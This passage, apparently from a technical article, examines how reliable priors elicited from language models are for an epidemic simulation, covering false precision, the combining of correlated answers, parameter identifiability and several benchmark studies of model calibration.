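The survey result happened to equal the true value exactly, but the narrow prior still pulls the estimate halfway back to 0.55. The forecast now includes an outbreak, but at less than half its true size. The posterior interval for $c$ excludes the true value, and it is narrower than the interval before the survey, even though the survey result is far from the prior. Adding counts always narrows a prior as strong as this one, whether or not the new counts resemble the old ones.

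More data of this kind would eventually correct the error. If 350 of 1,000 people isolated, the narrow prior would give a posterior mean of 0.368, which the wide prior reaches with 100 people. Because of the false precision, the modeller therefore needs 900 more observations to reach the same estimate, and a modeller who turned to a language model for lack of data is unlikely to have them.

### Why asking again may not help

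Language models give slightly different answers when asked repeatedly, so as a precaution a modeller can ask twenty times and combine the priors. The result depends heavily on the method of combining them. One method, moment matching, averages the centres and sets the new variance to the average stated variance plus the variance between the centres. The combined prior is therefore never narrower than a typical answer.

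Another method multiplies the densities. For $K$ normal priors with the same scale $s$, the product has scale $s/\sqrt{K}$. Zou and Liu prove that this is exactly right if the answers have independent errors of the stated size and the modeller knows nothing else about the parameter. But if the language model returns Beta(55, 45) all twenty times, the product is Beta(1081, 881), which has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.57 and carries as much weight as data from nearly 2,000 people. The survey that moved the mean of a single prior from 0.55 to 0.45 now moves it only to 0.54, and the simulation still shows no large outbreak.

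*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) recommends the logarithmic opinion pool, a milder version of multiplying the densities together. It first raises each density to a power, and the powers sum to one. Two Beta priors with powers of one half produce a Beta prior with the average of their counts, and twenty identical priors return the original. This avoids the false precision of plain multiplication but does not correct a wrong centre.

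To see why the centre doesn't improve, write the centre of answer $k$ as

$$m_k = \theta + b + \eta_k$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $\eta_k$ is the part that varies from answer to answer. Averaging removes the $\eta_k$ and leaves $b$. Suppose $b$ equals one stated standard deviation, a rather modest error, and the $\eta_k$ vary independently by as much as the stated scale implies. The 95% interval of a single answer then contains the truth 83% of the time. After the modeller multiplies four answers, coverage is 48%, and after twenty it is below 1%.

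Zou and Liu found the same pattern in real answers when they asked a language model twenty times for the coefficients in a study of diabetes progression. The averaged centre was displaced from the best-measured values by 0.72, the same as for a single answer. Multiplying the answers made the prior much narrower, and the coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10%.

The priors were also tested against randomly generated coefficients, about which the language models could have no information. With 20 observations, prediction error (log-loss) was 0.111 higher with a multiplied prior than with a simple prior centred on zero. With 100 observations the gap was 0.138, because predictions from the simple prior improved with more data while those from the multiplied prior hardly changed. The moment-matched prior's excess error over the simple prior fell from 0.046 with 20 observations to 0.028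 with 100.

Panels of human experts have the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent experts a correlated panel is worth. Let each of $k$ experts have an error with variance $s^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of their estimates has an error variance of $s^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$, while the average of $n$ independent experts has $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

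$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Twenty answers with $\rho = 0.95$ are worth $20/19.05$, or about 1.05 independent answers. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even a million answers would be worth only about 1.053. At $\rho = 0.5$, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent experts. Clemen and Winkler called these upper bounds "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe it as surprising how little each further correlated expert adds.

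A sound method of combining answers must allow for this. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives each of $N$ fully redundant experts one $N$th of the weight that expert would get alone, so the whole panel counts as one person. For the town, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cuts the combined weight of the twenty answers from the equivalent of nearly 2,000 people to about 105. That is still far too much, because the formula corrects only the double counting and assumes that the stated width of a single answer is right.

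The correlation in the formula is easy to misread, because repeated answers to one question can look entirely independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 language models for rough estimates of hundreds of quantities. They split each error (on a logarithmic scale) into a language model's average error over all questions, $\mu$, its further error on the question at hand, and the variation between its answers to that question. If the second part has variance $A$ and the third has variance $B$, the average of $N$ answers has an expected squared error of

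$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Averaging shrinks only the last term. The median, the trimmed mean and any other rule whose result shifts by the same amount when all its inputs shift equally also leave the shared error $A$ unchanged. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted what all answers to a question had in common, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. But thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, because $A$ made up about nine tenths of the variance.

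Close agreement among twenty answers is therefore evidence that $B$ is small, but a modeller can't infer anything about $A$ from it. A language model that gives 0.55 as a default answer will give it very consistently.

Changing the prompt or the language model helps only as far as it lowers $\rho$. Zou and Liu measured correlations of around 0.9 or higher across draws, paraphrases and vendors. In some other tasks, correlations between different language models are lower. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and the last four language models together added only 0.2 of a vote. Kohli's task had a small set of possible labels, so the figure may not apply to priors for numerical quantities.

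Zou and Liu also consider a more careful statistical model, which gives each language model its own bias and stops repeated answers from shrinking the uncertainty below the spread between language models. It can't correct a bias common to all of them, because that bias shifts every answer equally and no method that uses only the answers can tell it apart from the true value. Correcting it requires outside data. In the town, a random sample of a dozen infected people would be enough. Their isolation rate would typically be off by about 0.14, which is less than the 0.20 error in the elicited centre.

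### Parameters the data cannot pin down

So far the data have been direct measurements of $c$, and a large enough survey could overcome any bad prior that gave the true value some probability. Daily case numbers may never overcome such a prior, because in the town they depend on $c$ only through $R = R_0(1-c)$.

Suppose sick pay would raise $c$ by 0.10. Its effect then differs between combinations of $R_0$ and $c$ that have the same $R$ today.

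| $R_0$ | $c$ | Infected share now | Infected share with sick pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.35 | 42% | 18% |
| 2.36 | 0.45 | 42% | 12% |
| 2.89 | 0.55 | 42% | 2% |

All three rows fit the observed epidemic equally well. A modeller who fixes $c$ at the elicited 0.55 and fits $R_0$ will match the data very well but wrongly conclude that sick pay almost ends the epidemic, when 18% of the town would still fall ill.

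A full Bayesian analysis doesn't escape the problem. Because the likelihood depends on $c$ only through $R$, the posterior for $c$ is

$$p(c \mid \text{data}) = \int p(c \mid R)\; p(R \mid \text{data})\, dR$$

The factor $p(c \mid R)$ comes entirely from the prior. As case data accumulate, $p(R \mid \text{data})$ concentrates around the true value of 1.3, and the posterior for $c$ approaches $p(c \mid R = 1.3)$, the prior distribution of $c$ given that value of $R$. More case data will not change this distribution.

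The priors also determine how much each parameter changes when the expected result differs from the data. On a logarithmic scale, $\ln R = \ln R_0 + \ln(1-c)$. If the two terms on the right have independent normal priors and the data determine their sum, each term shifts in proportion to its prior variance to close the gap between the expected and observed sums. Beta(55, 45) gives $\ln(1-c)$ a standard deviation of about 0.11. Suppose the prior for $R_0$ is correctly centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log scale, so that its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

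Together these priors lead the modeller to expect $R = 0.9$, but the data show 1.3. Fitting the model closes four fifths of this gap by raising $R_0$ from the correct value of 2 to about 2.7, while $c$ falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. Because the prior on $c$ is narrow, its error stays mostly uncorrected and makes the estimate of $R_0$ wrong, even though the prior on $R_0$ was right. With the wider prior Beta(5.5, 4.5) on $c$, the fit mostly corrects $c$, which falls to about 0.42, and $R_0$ rises only to 2.2.

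Di Molfetta's *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models* (2016) describes structural identifiability as the question of whether a given model structure and set of measurements determine the parameters at all. The town's equation is simple enough that we can answer this by inspection. An agent-based simulation with households, workplaces and delays before isolation may break the exact equivalence, since people who isolate might still infect their families and leave a recognisable pattern. But it also has many more parameters that can compensate for each other, and usually no formula that shows which ones do.

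*Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) examines a much simpler simulation, in which agents influence each other only if their opinions are close. It uses its identifiability results to warn about more complex agent-based models in economics and biology.

A longer record of total cases could not distinguish the rows of the table, but either of two other kinds of data could. A survey of infected people measures $c$ independently of $R_0$, and contact tracing of people who did not isolate measures $R_0$ independently of $c$.

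Where such data are missing, a wide prior at least avoids ruling out alternatives. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) fits a simulation of how cells form the fish's skin patterns. Its priors are so wide that their extreme values switch off individual rules of cell interaction, which turns the fitting into a comparison of 81 candidate sets of rules. One posterior has two peaks, and the second reveals a simpler set of rules that also agrees with the data. A narrow prior around the expected values would have excluded those rules.

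## Elicited numbers scored against measured values

A prior does harm when its displacement is large compared with its stated scale. Researchers cannot check the displacement of a prior for $c$ until $c$ has been measured, but they can ask a language model for priors on quantities that have already been measured and compare those priors with the measured values. The main difficulty is finding quantities whose measured values were not in the language model's training data.

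### Statistics that nobody has published

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) created such quantities by randomly filtering job data from Glassdoor, company finances from Pitchbook and the US health survey NHANES. A program picked up to three conditions, kept the rows that met them and computed an average. One example is the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a given threshold. The program skipped groups that were too small, and each added condition had to shift the average by at least 5%, so that the well-known overall figure would be a poor answer.

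Of the 178 resulting statistics, 19 describe a whole dataset and 159 describe a filtered group. Some of the 19 may well have been published. The other 159 are random combinations that hardly anyone would have had a reason to publish, so a language model has to estimate them from related facts.

Renda and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They dropped the smaller Llama from the main analysis because it misread the units. For every statistic, each language model chose a normal, lognormal or Beta distribution and the distribution's parameters.

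An error of four kilograms is hard to compare with an error of four million dollars. Renda and colleagues therefore compared each language model with a tiny survey, namely a nearly flat prior updated with five random observations from the group in question. If $m_i$ is the centre of the prior for statistic $i$, $\theta_i$ the true value and $\hat\theta_i$ the estimate from five observations, then

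$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\sum_i |m_i-\theta_i|}{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the many sets of five observations that might have come up. A ratio below 1 means that the language model's centres are more accurate than five observations. For most of the language models the ratio was no better than about 1, and for some it was clearly worse. This is the basis for the paper's summary that an elicited prior is worth about five observations.

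If the true $c$ is 0.35, a flat prior updated with observations of only five infected people gives an estimate that is off by 0.13 on average. In the town, an estimate of 0.48 lowers the forecast from 42% infected to about 8%, and an estimate of 0.22 raises it to 62%. The prior Beta(55, 45) implies as much information as observations of a hundred people, twenty times what these language models typically provided.

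The figure of five is also an average over very different subjects. For o4-mini, Renda and colleagues counted how often the prior's centre was closer to the truth than the estimate from a survey of 5, 10, 20 or 30 observations. They then updated both this prior and a flat prior with the same observations, and counted how often o4-mini's prior gave the closer result.

| Data | How often closer | 5 observations | 10 observations | 20 observations | 30 observations |
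|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Glassdoor) | Prior alone | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| | Prior with data | 71.4% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| Companies (Pitchbook) | Prior alone | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| | Prior with data | 69.6% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Health (NHANES) | Prior alone | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| | Prior with data | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

The prior was about as accurate as an estimate from ten to twenty observations on health, but less accurate than an estimate from five on jobs. On company finances, it was more accurate about half the time, regardless of the number of observations. This is probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even a sample of thirty companies gives a poor estimate of the average.

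### Inaccurate alone, useful with data

Thirty observations gave a better estimate than o4-mini's prior for more than nine out of ten job statistics, but adding the prior to those observations improved the estimate 70.5% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that a prior only adjusts the estimate from the data, and adjusts it most when the data are furthest from the prior. Suppose the mean salary in some group is \$60,000, and thirty job adverts estimate it with a standard error of \$3,000. A prior centred at \$70,000 with a scale of \$10,000 is almost always a worse estimate than the adverts on its own, but it has a weight of only about 8% in the posterior. If the adverts average \$57,000, the prior raises the estimate to \$58,100, which removes more than a third of the error. If they average \$63,000, it raises the estimate to \$63,600, which adds a fifth to the error. Over all possible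 samples, the mean squared error falls from 9 to about 8.3 (in millions of dollars squared).

As with the priors for $c$, the gain depends on the stated scale, and a scale of \$3,000 would triple the mean squared error. Even with a suitable scale, the prior in the salary example improves the estimate in only about 44% of samples. It lowers the average error because its gains are larger than its losses. A win rate of 70% or 80% therefore needs another explanation, which may be that two errors cancel. Salaries and company funding include a few very large values, which small samples usually miss, so the average of a small sample is more often too low than too high. All the language models tended to overestimate, and an overestimate pulls a low average up toward the true value. If the errors did cancel, a crude rule such as adding a little to the sample average would have produced some of the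 same gain with no knowledge of the domain, but Renda and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Win rates also leave out the size of the gain. After thirty observations, the two estimates may differ by so little that it hardly matters which is closer.

To judge centre and width together, Renda and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,\theta)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{x\ge\theta\}\right)^2dx$$

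Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the prior gives to values up to $x$, and the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The score is zero if the prior puts all its probability on the true value, and it grows if the prior is displaced or too wide. Relative to five observations, o4-mini scored 1.01 on companies, 1.17 on health and 2.42 on jobs, where 1 is a tie and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31. The only score below 1 was o3-mini's 0.99 on companies. The centres of o4-mini's health priors beat five observations on three quarters of the statistics, but the priors still scored worse on this measure because large misses and badly chosen widths outweighed the small improvements.

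### Intervals that miss the truth

The language models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions to a newer set of eleven. Nine could reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat served as controls without reasoning.

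Four datasets supplied a hundred questions each: NHANES and Glassdoor again, national health statistics from the NCD-RisC network, and answers to a Big Five personality test. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. As in OpenEstimate, the correct answers came from raw data and had not been published in that form. Each response had to include an estimate and a 95% interval.

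The language models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conformal prediction, a statistical correction that widens the intervals, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but it requires questions with known answers.

Some of the shortfall may come from the wording of the prompt for personality traits, which asked for "a 95% confidence interval", a term that normally describes the sampling error of a survey. If a language model gives the margin of error of a large survey, the interval will be narrow even if the estimate is poor. Renda and colleagues asked explicitly for uncertainty about the population value, and their results were less extreme. Still, even with the best language models, an interval had to extend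 three stated standard deviations either side of the estimate to cover 80% of the true values for companies, whereas a calibrated normal prior needs about 1.3. For jobs, the stated uncertainty was too wide.

Calibration thus seems to depend on the subject as well as the language model. In November 2026, Zou and Liu found that Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients in a study of diabetes but only four of ten in a study of breast cancer. A modeller who has checked a language model's intervals on one topic can't assume they will be well calibrated on another.

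More reasoning did not reliably make the estimates more accurate. Hobor and colleagues ran the nine reasoning systems at low, medium or high effort where the system allowed it. They measured accuracy by the median percentage error, so an error of 23% on a true value of 40% means an estimate of about 31% or 49%.

| Language model | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort | No valid answer, low effort | No valid answer, high effort |
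|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9% | 20.9% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9% | 24.2% | 88.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 37.3% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 82.4% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9% | 91.0% | 25.0% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.2 improved a lot with more reasoning effort, mostly between low and medium. DeepSeek-Reasoner seems to have got much worse, but at low effort, on nearly nine in ten questions, it reached its output limit before giving an answer, and the few it did answer were probably easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro's figures have a milder form of the same problem. Across all nine models, neither accuracy nor coverage changed significantly with effort, although the intervals became wider. Renda and colleagues likewise found no real difference in o4-mini's results from more reasoning, different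 instructions, or asking for quantiles instead of a mean and standard deviation.

The choice of language model mattered far more than the effort. But median errors of 80% or 90% are suspiciously large for questions like these. Some may come from format mix-ups, such as answering 0.4 instead of 40, rather than from missing knowledge. OpenEstimate's smaller Llama failed through a mistake of this kind, which a modeller can catch by reading the answers.

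Web search made the estimates worse overall. In a small trial with four language models, the version with search was closer to the truth on only 39.8% of matched questions. The median absolute error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, from 5.5 to 2.6, but with only 32 questions this could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search interferes when a language model's built-in knowledge of the subject is already good. Sonnet does not fit this explanation, since its median error on the full set of questions was even larger than GPT-5.2's.

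Another explanation is that the exact statistic was not online. A search would then return a published figure for a different age group, year or definition, and the language model may have relied on it too heavily. The same mistake could occur with the British surveys of self-isolation, which use different definitions.

### More recent language models

Nobody appears to have repeated either test with the leading language models of late 2026. Other evidence suggests that language models have improved but are still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked language models for 90% intervals on forecasting questions and let them search for information first. Coverage was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors. These coverage rates are much closer to their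 target than those of Hobor and colleagues, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gain to better language models.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports more recent evidence of confident guessing in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and allows the language model to decline to answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right. The accuracy score does little to reward declining, because Artificial Analysis calculates it over all questions, including unanswered ones.

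This test doesn't ask for intervals, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's priors are calibrated. It does show that a language model can answer more questions correctly than almost any other and still often give a wrong answer when it should have declined. Someone who asks it for $c$ will probably get a number, whether or not that number is accurate.

### Low guesses for common conditions

Hobor and colleagues also compared the estimates with a baseline that answers 50% to every question about a percentage. The language models were closer to the true value than the baseline was on 88.9% of personality questions, 69.6% of NCD-RisC questions, 65.7% of Glassdoor questions and 60.9% of NHANES questions. On NHANES, the median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

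Hobor and colleagues conclude that language models default to low figures when uncertain about health. Their evidence is that the models beat the rule on 97.5% of conditions that affect fewer than 20% of people, but on only 57.8% of those that affect more than half.

The first of these figures is weak evidence. If the true value is 10%, any guess between 0 and 50% beats the rule, so a language model that always answered 18% would beat it on every rare condition. The same effect may partly explain the high score on the personality questions. They were about extreme personality scores, which few people have, so a language model that guessed low by default would seem to have expertise.

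The second figure shows that the language models' answers did respond to the question. When the truth is above 50%, only an estimate that is also above 50% can be closer than the rule. The models must therefore have given more than 50% for at least 57.8% of the common conditions, which a constant answer of 18% could not do. For the other 42% or so, the estimate was either below 50% or far too high, and the low median suggests that most were too low. The same set of estimates can reflect both information about the domain and a pull towards a habitual answer.

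The errors also don't always run in the same direction. The language models in OpenEstimate overestimated, even on NHANES, where most of the quantities were averages such as weight or cholesterol. Those in the later study underestimated percentages from the same survey. A modeller therefore can't correct $c$ by adding or subtracting a standard amount without first finding out whether the language model tends to overestimate or underestimate on similar questions.

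### Priors put to work in an analysis

A prior might also be judged by whether it improves a real analysis. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked a language model for normal priors on the coefficients of a predictive model and combined several of its answers into a mixture. They applied this method to predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which requires labels confirming whether each person had an infection. These labels are slow to collect.

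The first version of *Using Large Language Models for Expert Prior Elicitation in Predictive Modelling* (2024) reports that the elicited priors matched an uninformative prior's accuracy with 55% fewer labels, 200 days earlier in a clinical study. The May 2025 revision reports that the gain was 220 days and that the elicited priors needed about 15 labels to match the uninformative prior's peak accuracy.

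The uninformative prior was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it differed from the elicited prior in both centre and scale. Some of the gain may therefore come from narrower priors rather than from the language model's knowledge. Zou and Liu ruled this out in their own tests by giving both priors the same scale.

Capstick and colleagues also asked whether the prior elicited from a language model is the one it actually uses. A language model can predict directly from example cases in the prompt, a method called in-context learning, and those predictions imply a prior. If the elicited prior matched this implied prior, and the language model updated it by Bayes' theorem and assumed the same linear relationship, then direct prediction and the elicited prior should give the same results.

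The elicited priors consistently predicted better than in-context learning, so at least one of the three conditions fails. The language model may generate the stated prior when asked, and that prior may differ from the one it uses in its predictions. This matters less to a modeller because the elicited prior, which predicted better, is also the one that can go into a simulation. But a language model's skill at predicting individual cases is poor evidence that the numbers it states are accurate. When the prompt specified only that a relationship was linear, the language model still returned numbers with high confidence.

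Riegler and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT version, which the paper calls both o4-mini and 4o-mini, for priors on the effects of six predictors of heart disease and eight influences on the strength of concrete. The moderately informative priors all had the right direction, such as a higher risk of heart disease for men and weaker concrete with more water, but their sizes were less reliable. For heart disease, all three models overstated the effect of age and understated that of sex, compared with the data.

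To score a prior, Riegler and colleagues measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from what the data alone would imply. If the data give an estimate with standard error $s$, and the prior is normal with scale $\tau$ and a centre at distance $d$ from that estimate, the divergence is

$$D = \ln\frac{\tau}{s} + \frac{s^2+d^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac12$$

A perfect match scores 0. For heart disease, Claude's cautious priors had the best average, 1.07, against 2.15 for its moderately informative ones. Gemini's averages were 1.55 and 4.04. A modeller using Claude or Gemini would therefore have done better with the cautious set, although each language model had assigned more confidence, 60% or 65%, to its moderately informative set. For concrete, the moderately informative priors scored better for both Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT's were so narrow that they averaged 22.50.

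The divergence gives similar scores to two very different faults. A prior as narrow as the data but three standard errors away scores 4.5, and it pulls the estimate 1.5 standard errors in the wrong direction. A correctly centred prior a hundred times as wide as the data scores 4.1 and has almost no effect. Both faults occurred for heart disease, though only the first would damage an analysis. Gemini's moderately informative priors averaged 4.04 largely because they were overconfident, and ChatGPT's cautious ones averaged 4.19 because they were extremely wide.

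The data are also an imperfect standard. In the heart dataset, 46% of the people had the disease, far more than in the general population. A prior that describes the general population correctly could look wrong against this dataset, and Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the prior or the data.

None of the priors improved predictions significantly. For heart disease, the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.1753 without a prior to 0.1737 with the best one. Riegler and colleagues expected this because both datasets were large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the benefit that Capstick and colleagues found with about 15 labels.

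### Fewer patients in clinical trials

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, make a bolder claim: that elicited priors could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. They used the control group of a prostate cancer trial, with 468 patients at 125 sites, and predicted how many adverse events, such as side effects, each patient would have. The number of events for a patient at site $j$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_j$, and the site means vary according to a Gamma distribution:

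$$\lambda_j \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \alpha \sim \mathrm{Exp}(r_\alpha), \qquad \beta \sim \mathrm{Exp}(r_\beta)$$

The language model supplied only the two rates, $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$. The baseline, from an earlier analysis of the same trial, set both to 0.1. Arai and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine. They ran each model at three levels of randomness and with two prompts, only one of which described the disease, for a total of twelve settings.

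In the paper's results, elicited priors scored better than the baseline in five of the twelve settings, worse in six, and matched it exactly in one. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that every elicited prior outperformed the baseline. The baseline's average predictive score was −3.963, where higher is better. The best setting scored −3.842, a lead of 0.121, while scores varied by 0.294 or more between the parts of the data used for testing.

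Arai and colleagues then tested the best setting with less data. With 80% of the training patients it scored −4.093, compared with −4.103 for the baseline with all of them, and they infer that the elicited prior makes 66 of the 328 patients unnecessary. The difference of 0.010 is much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.107 and 0.136 across repetitions. The elicited prior also did no better with all of the patients (−4.094) than with 80%. The last fifth of the data apparently added nothing, so the baseline might have scored as well without it too. The published results do not include the baseline's score at 80%, which would show whether it did.

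In the paper's sample responses, Llama gave rates of 0.5 and 0.1 whether or not the prompt mentioned prostate cancer. Describing the disease lowered the predictive score in four out of six comparisons. Arai and colleagues take this as a sign that general clinical expertise is enough, but the results would look the same if the models were giving default answers.

The sample responses also imply event counts that differ fifty- or a hundredfold. The average number of events per patient is $\alpha/\beta$, and its prior median is $r_\beta/r_\alpha$. That median is 0.2 events for Llama, 10 for MedGemma's rates without the disease (0.1 and 1.0), and 20 for MedGemma's rates with the disease. The priors still led to similar predictions because exponential priors are wide and the trial had plenty of data. A good predictive score in such an analysis is therefore little evidence that the elicited numbers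 were right.

Better evidence that language models have useful medical knowledge comes from a study that did not involve priors. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 a few example patients and asked them to predict the outcomes of others. The three datasets, on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia, were released after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised them. With fewer than 50 example patients, the language models did better on average than conventional statistical methods, and their advantage depended on the description of the medical context.

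Much of this success requires getting only the direction of effects right. One of the main measures, the area under the ROC curve, depends on whether patients who die receive higher predicted risks than patients who survive. Doubling or halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Predictions that reflect only the fact that older sepsis patients die more often can therefore score fairly well, but a simulation needs accurate death rates.

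### From cholesterol to staying at home

The figure of five observations may not carry over to $c$. These studies could score the language models only because somebody had measured the answers, and a modeller asks for an elicited prior mainly when nobody has. Random filtering produces new statistics, but on familiar subjects. Millions of pages discuss weight, diabetes and cholesterol, and a language model that knows the overall averages can adjust them. It may have no such average to start from when estimating the share of people who would isolate with a new disease.

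A health statistic also has a fixed definition. NHANES measured cholesterol in a particular way in 2017 and 2018, and later events can't change the result. Isolation, by contrast, depends on sick pay, fear of the disease and what the neighbours do, so the value of $c$ may change before the simulation is finished. A policy in the simulation may even be designed to change it. A language model could therefore estimate last year's share perfectly and still give a poor prior for the next epidemic.

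Even the behaviour questions in these studies rely on what people say they do. NHANES respondents are asked whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and the correct answer to the test question is the share who say yes. Their replies are probably close to the truth, but replies about isolation may not be. In the British surveys, a far larger share of people said they would isolate than reported having done so. Text contains many statements of intentions, rules and advice, and far fewer observations of people breaking isolation. A language model could therefore predict survey answers well and still overestimate $c$.

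Some behavioural parameters, such as commuting times, household sizes and the number of people someone meets in a day, should be easier to estimate than this. They are ordinary population statistics, and the scores above are a reasonable guide to them. The town's $c$ is more like the NHANES percentages, on which the language models of early 2026 beat a constant guess of 50% only 60.9% of the time.

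## Experiments that separate domain knowledge from default answers

Comparing an elicited prior with measured values shows how far off the prior is, but not what the model's answer depended on. An experimenter can find this out by changing the question, for example by removing any mention of the domain, and checking whether the answer changes.

Zou and Liu did this in November 2026 with priors for regression coefficients. A regression predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, by adding up the effects of features such as floor area and age. All features are on a common scale, so a coefficient of 0.3 for floor area means that a house one standard deviation larger than average costs 0.3 standard deviations more, if its other features are the same. A coefficient of zero means no effect, so zero is the obvious default answer.

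Most of the audit's evidence about language models comes from one small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered three times for each of five datasets, with and without the feature names. Only Flash-Lite answered in the other tests, which used rearranged descriptions, recent house sales, invented physics problems, reworded prompts and 18 further datasets.

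### Questions without names

When labels replaced the names, Claude returned to its zero-centred default. Flash-Lite also gave centres at or near zero on all 28 problems, with scales mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. This default is sensible because coefficients in these units are usually small, but it contains no information about the specific problem.

Zou and Liu then forbade Flash-Lite to answer zero. Its new answers followed the order of the columns. The first coefficient was positive in every draw, the second negative in 94%, the third positive in 95% and the fourth negative in 83%. The coefficients also shrank in size in that order, starting from about 0.2. The signs were right 52% of the time, which is about chance.

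On the breast cancer data, these invented answers still correlated at 0.66 with the ones Flash-Lite gave when given the names, only because the first column happens to have a strong positive effect. Someone who tested only that dataset might have concluded that the language model could identify the variables despite the labels. A modeller who insists on an informative prior for $c$, the share of infected people who isolate, could likewise get a default answer.

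The useful part of the answers thus comes from the names, but a name like "floor area" could lead a model either to recall a table of coefficients or to draw on a general understanding of house prices. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tried to separate the two by varying how much the prompt revealed about the domain. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which experiments to run next on seven datasets whose results the researchers already had. One version of the prompt named every ingredient. An intermediate version replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept chemical properties such as charge and size. A third presented the task as a choice among unrelated words, such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

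The language models often did about as well with the labels as with the names. This suggests that they used the chemical properties, because they should have done much worse with the labels if they had relied on remembered results for particular compounds. However, in three of the seven datasets the amino acids kept their names in the version with labels, because any description would have identified them. The benefit of domain information was also small, with the full names worth about one batch of experiments out of ten compared with the unrelated words (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6 batches).

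Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five larger language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets with the variable names removed. Instead of asking for priors, they asked the language models to predict the outcome for a new row from up to 100 example rows in the prompt. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always giving the average.

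With five examples, the correct feature names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.34 and helped in 93 of 100 combinations of language model and dataset. With 100 examples, the gain was only 0.04. The names helped mainly when they were attached to the right features. Relevant names attached to the wrong features added 0.05, and names from an unrelated field made the predictions slightly worse.

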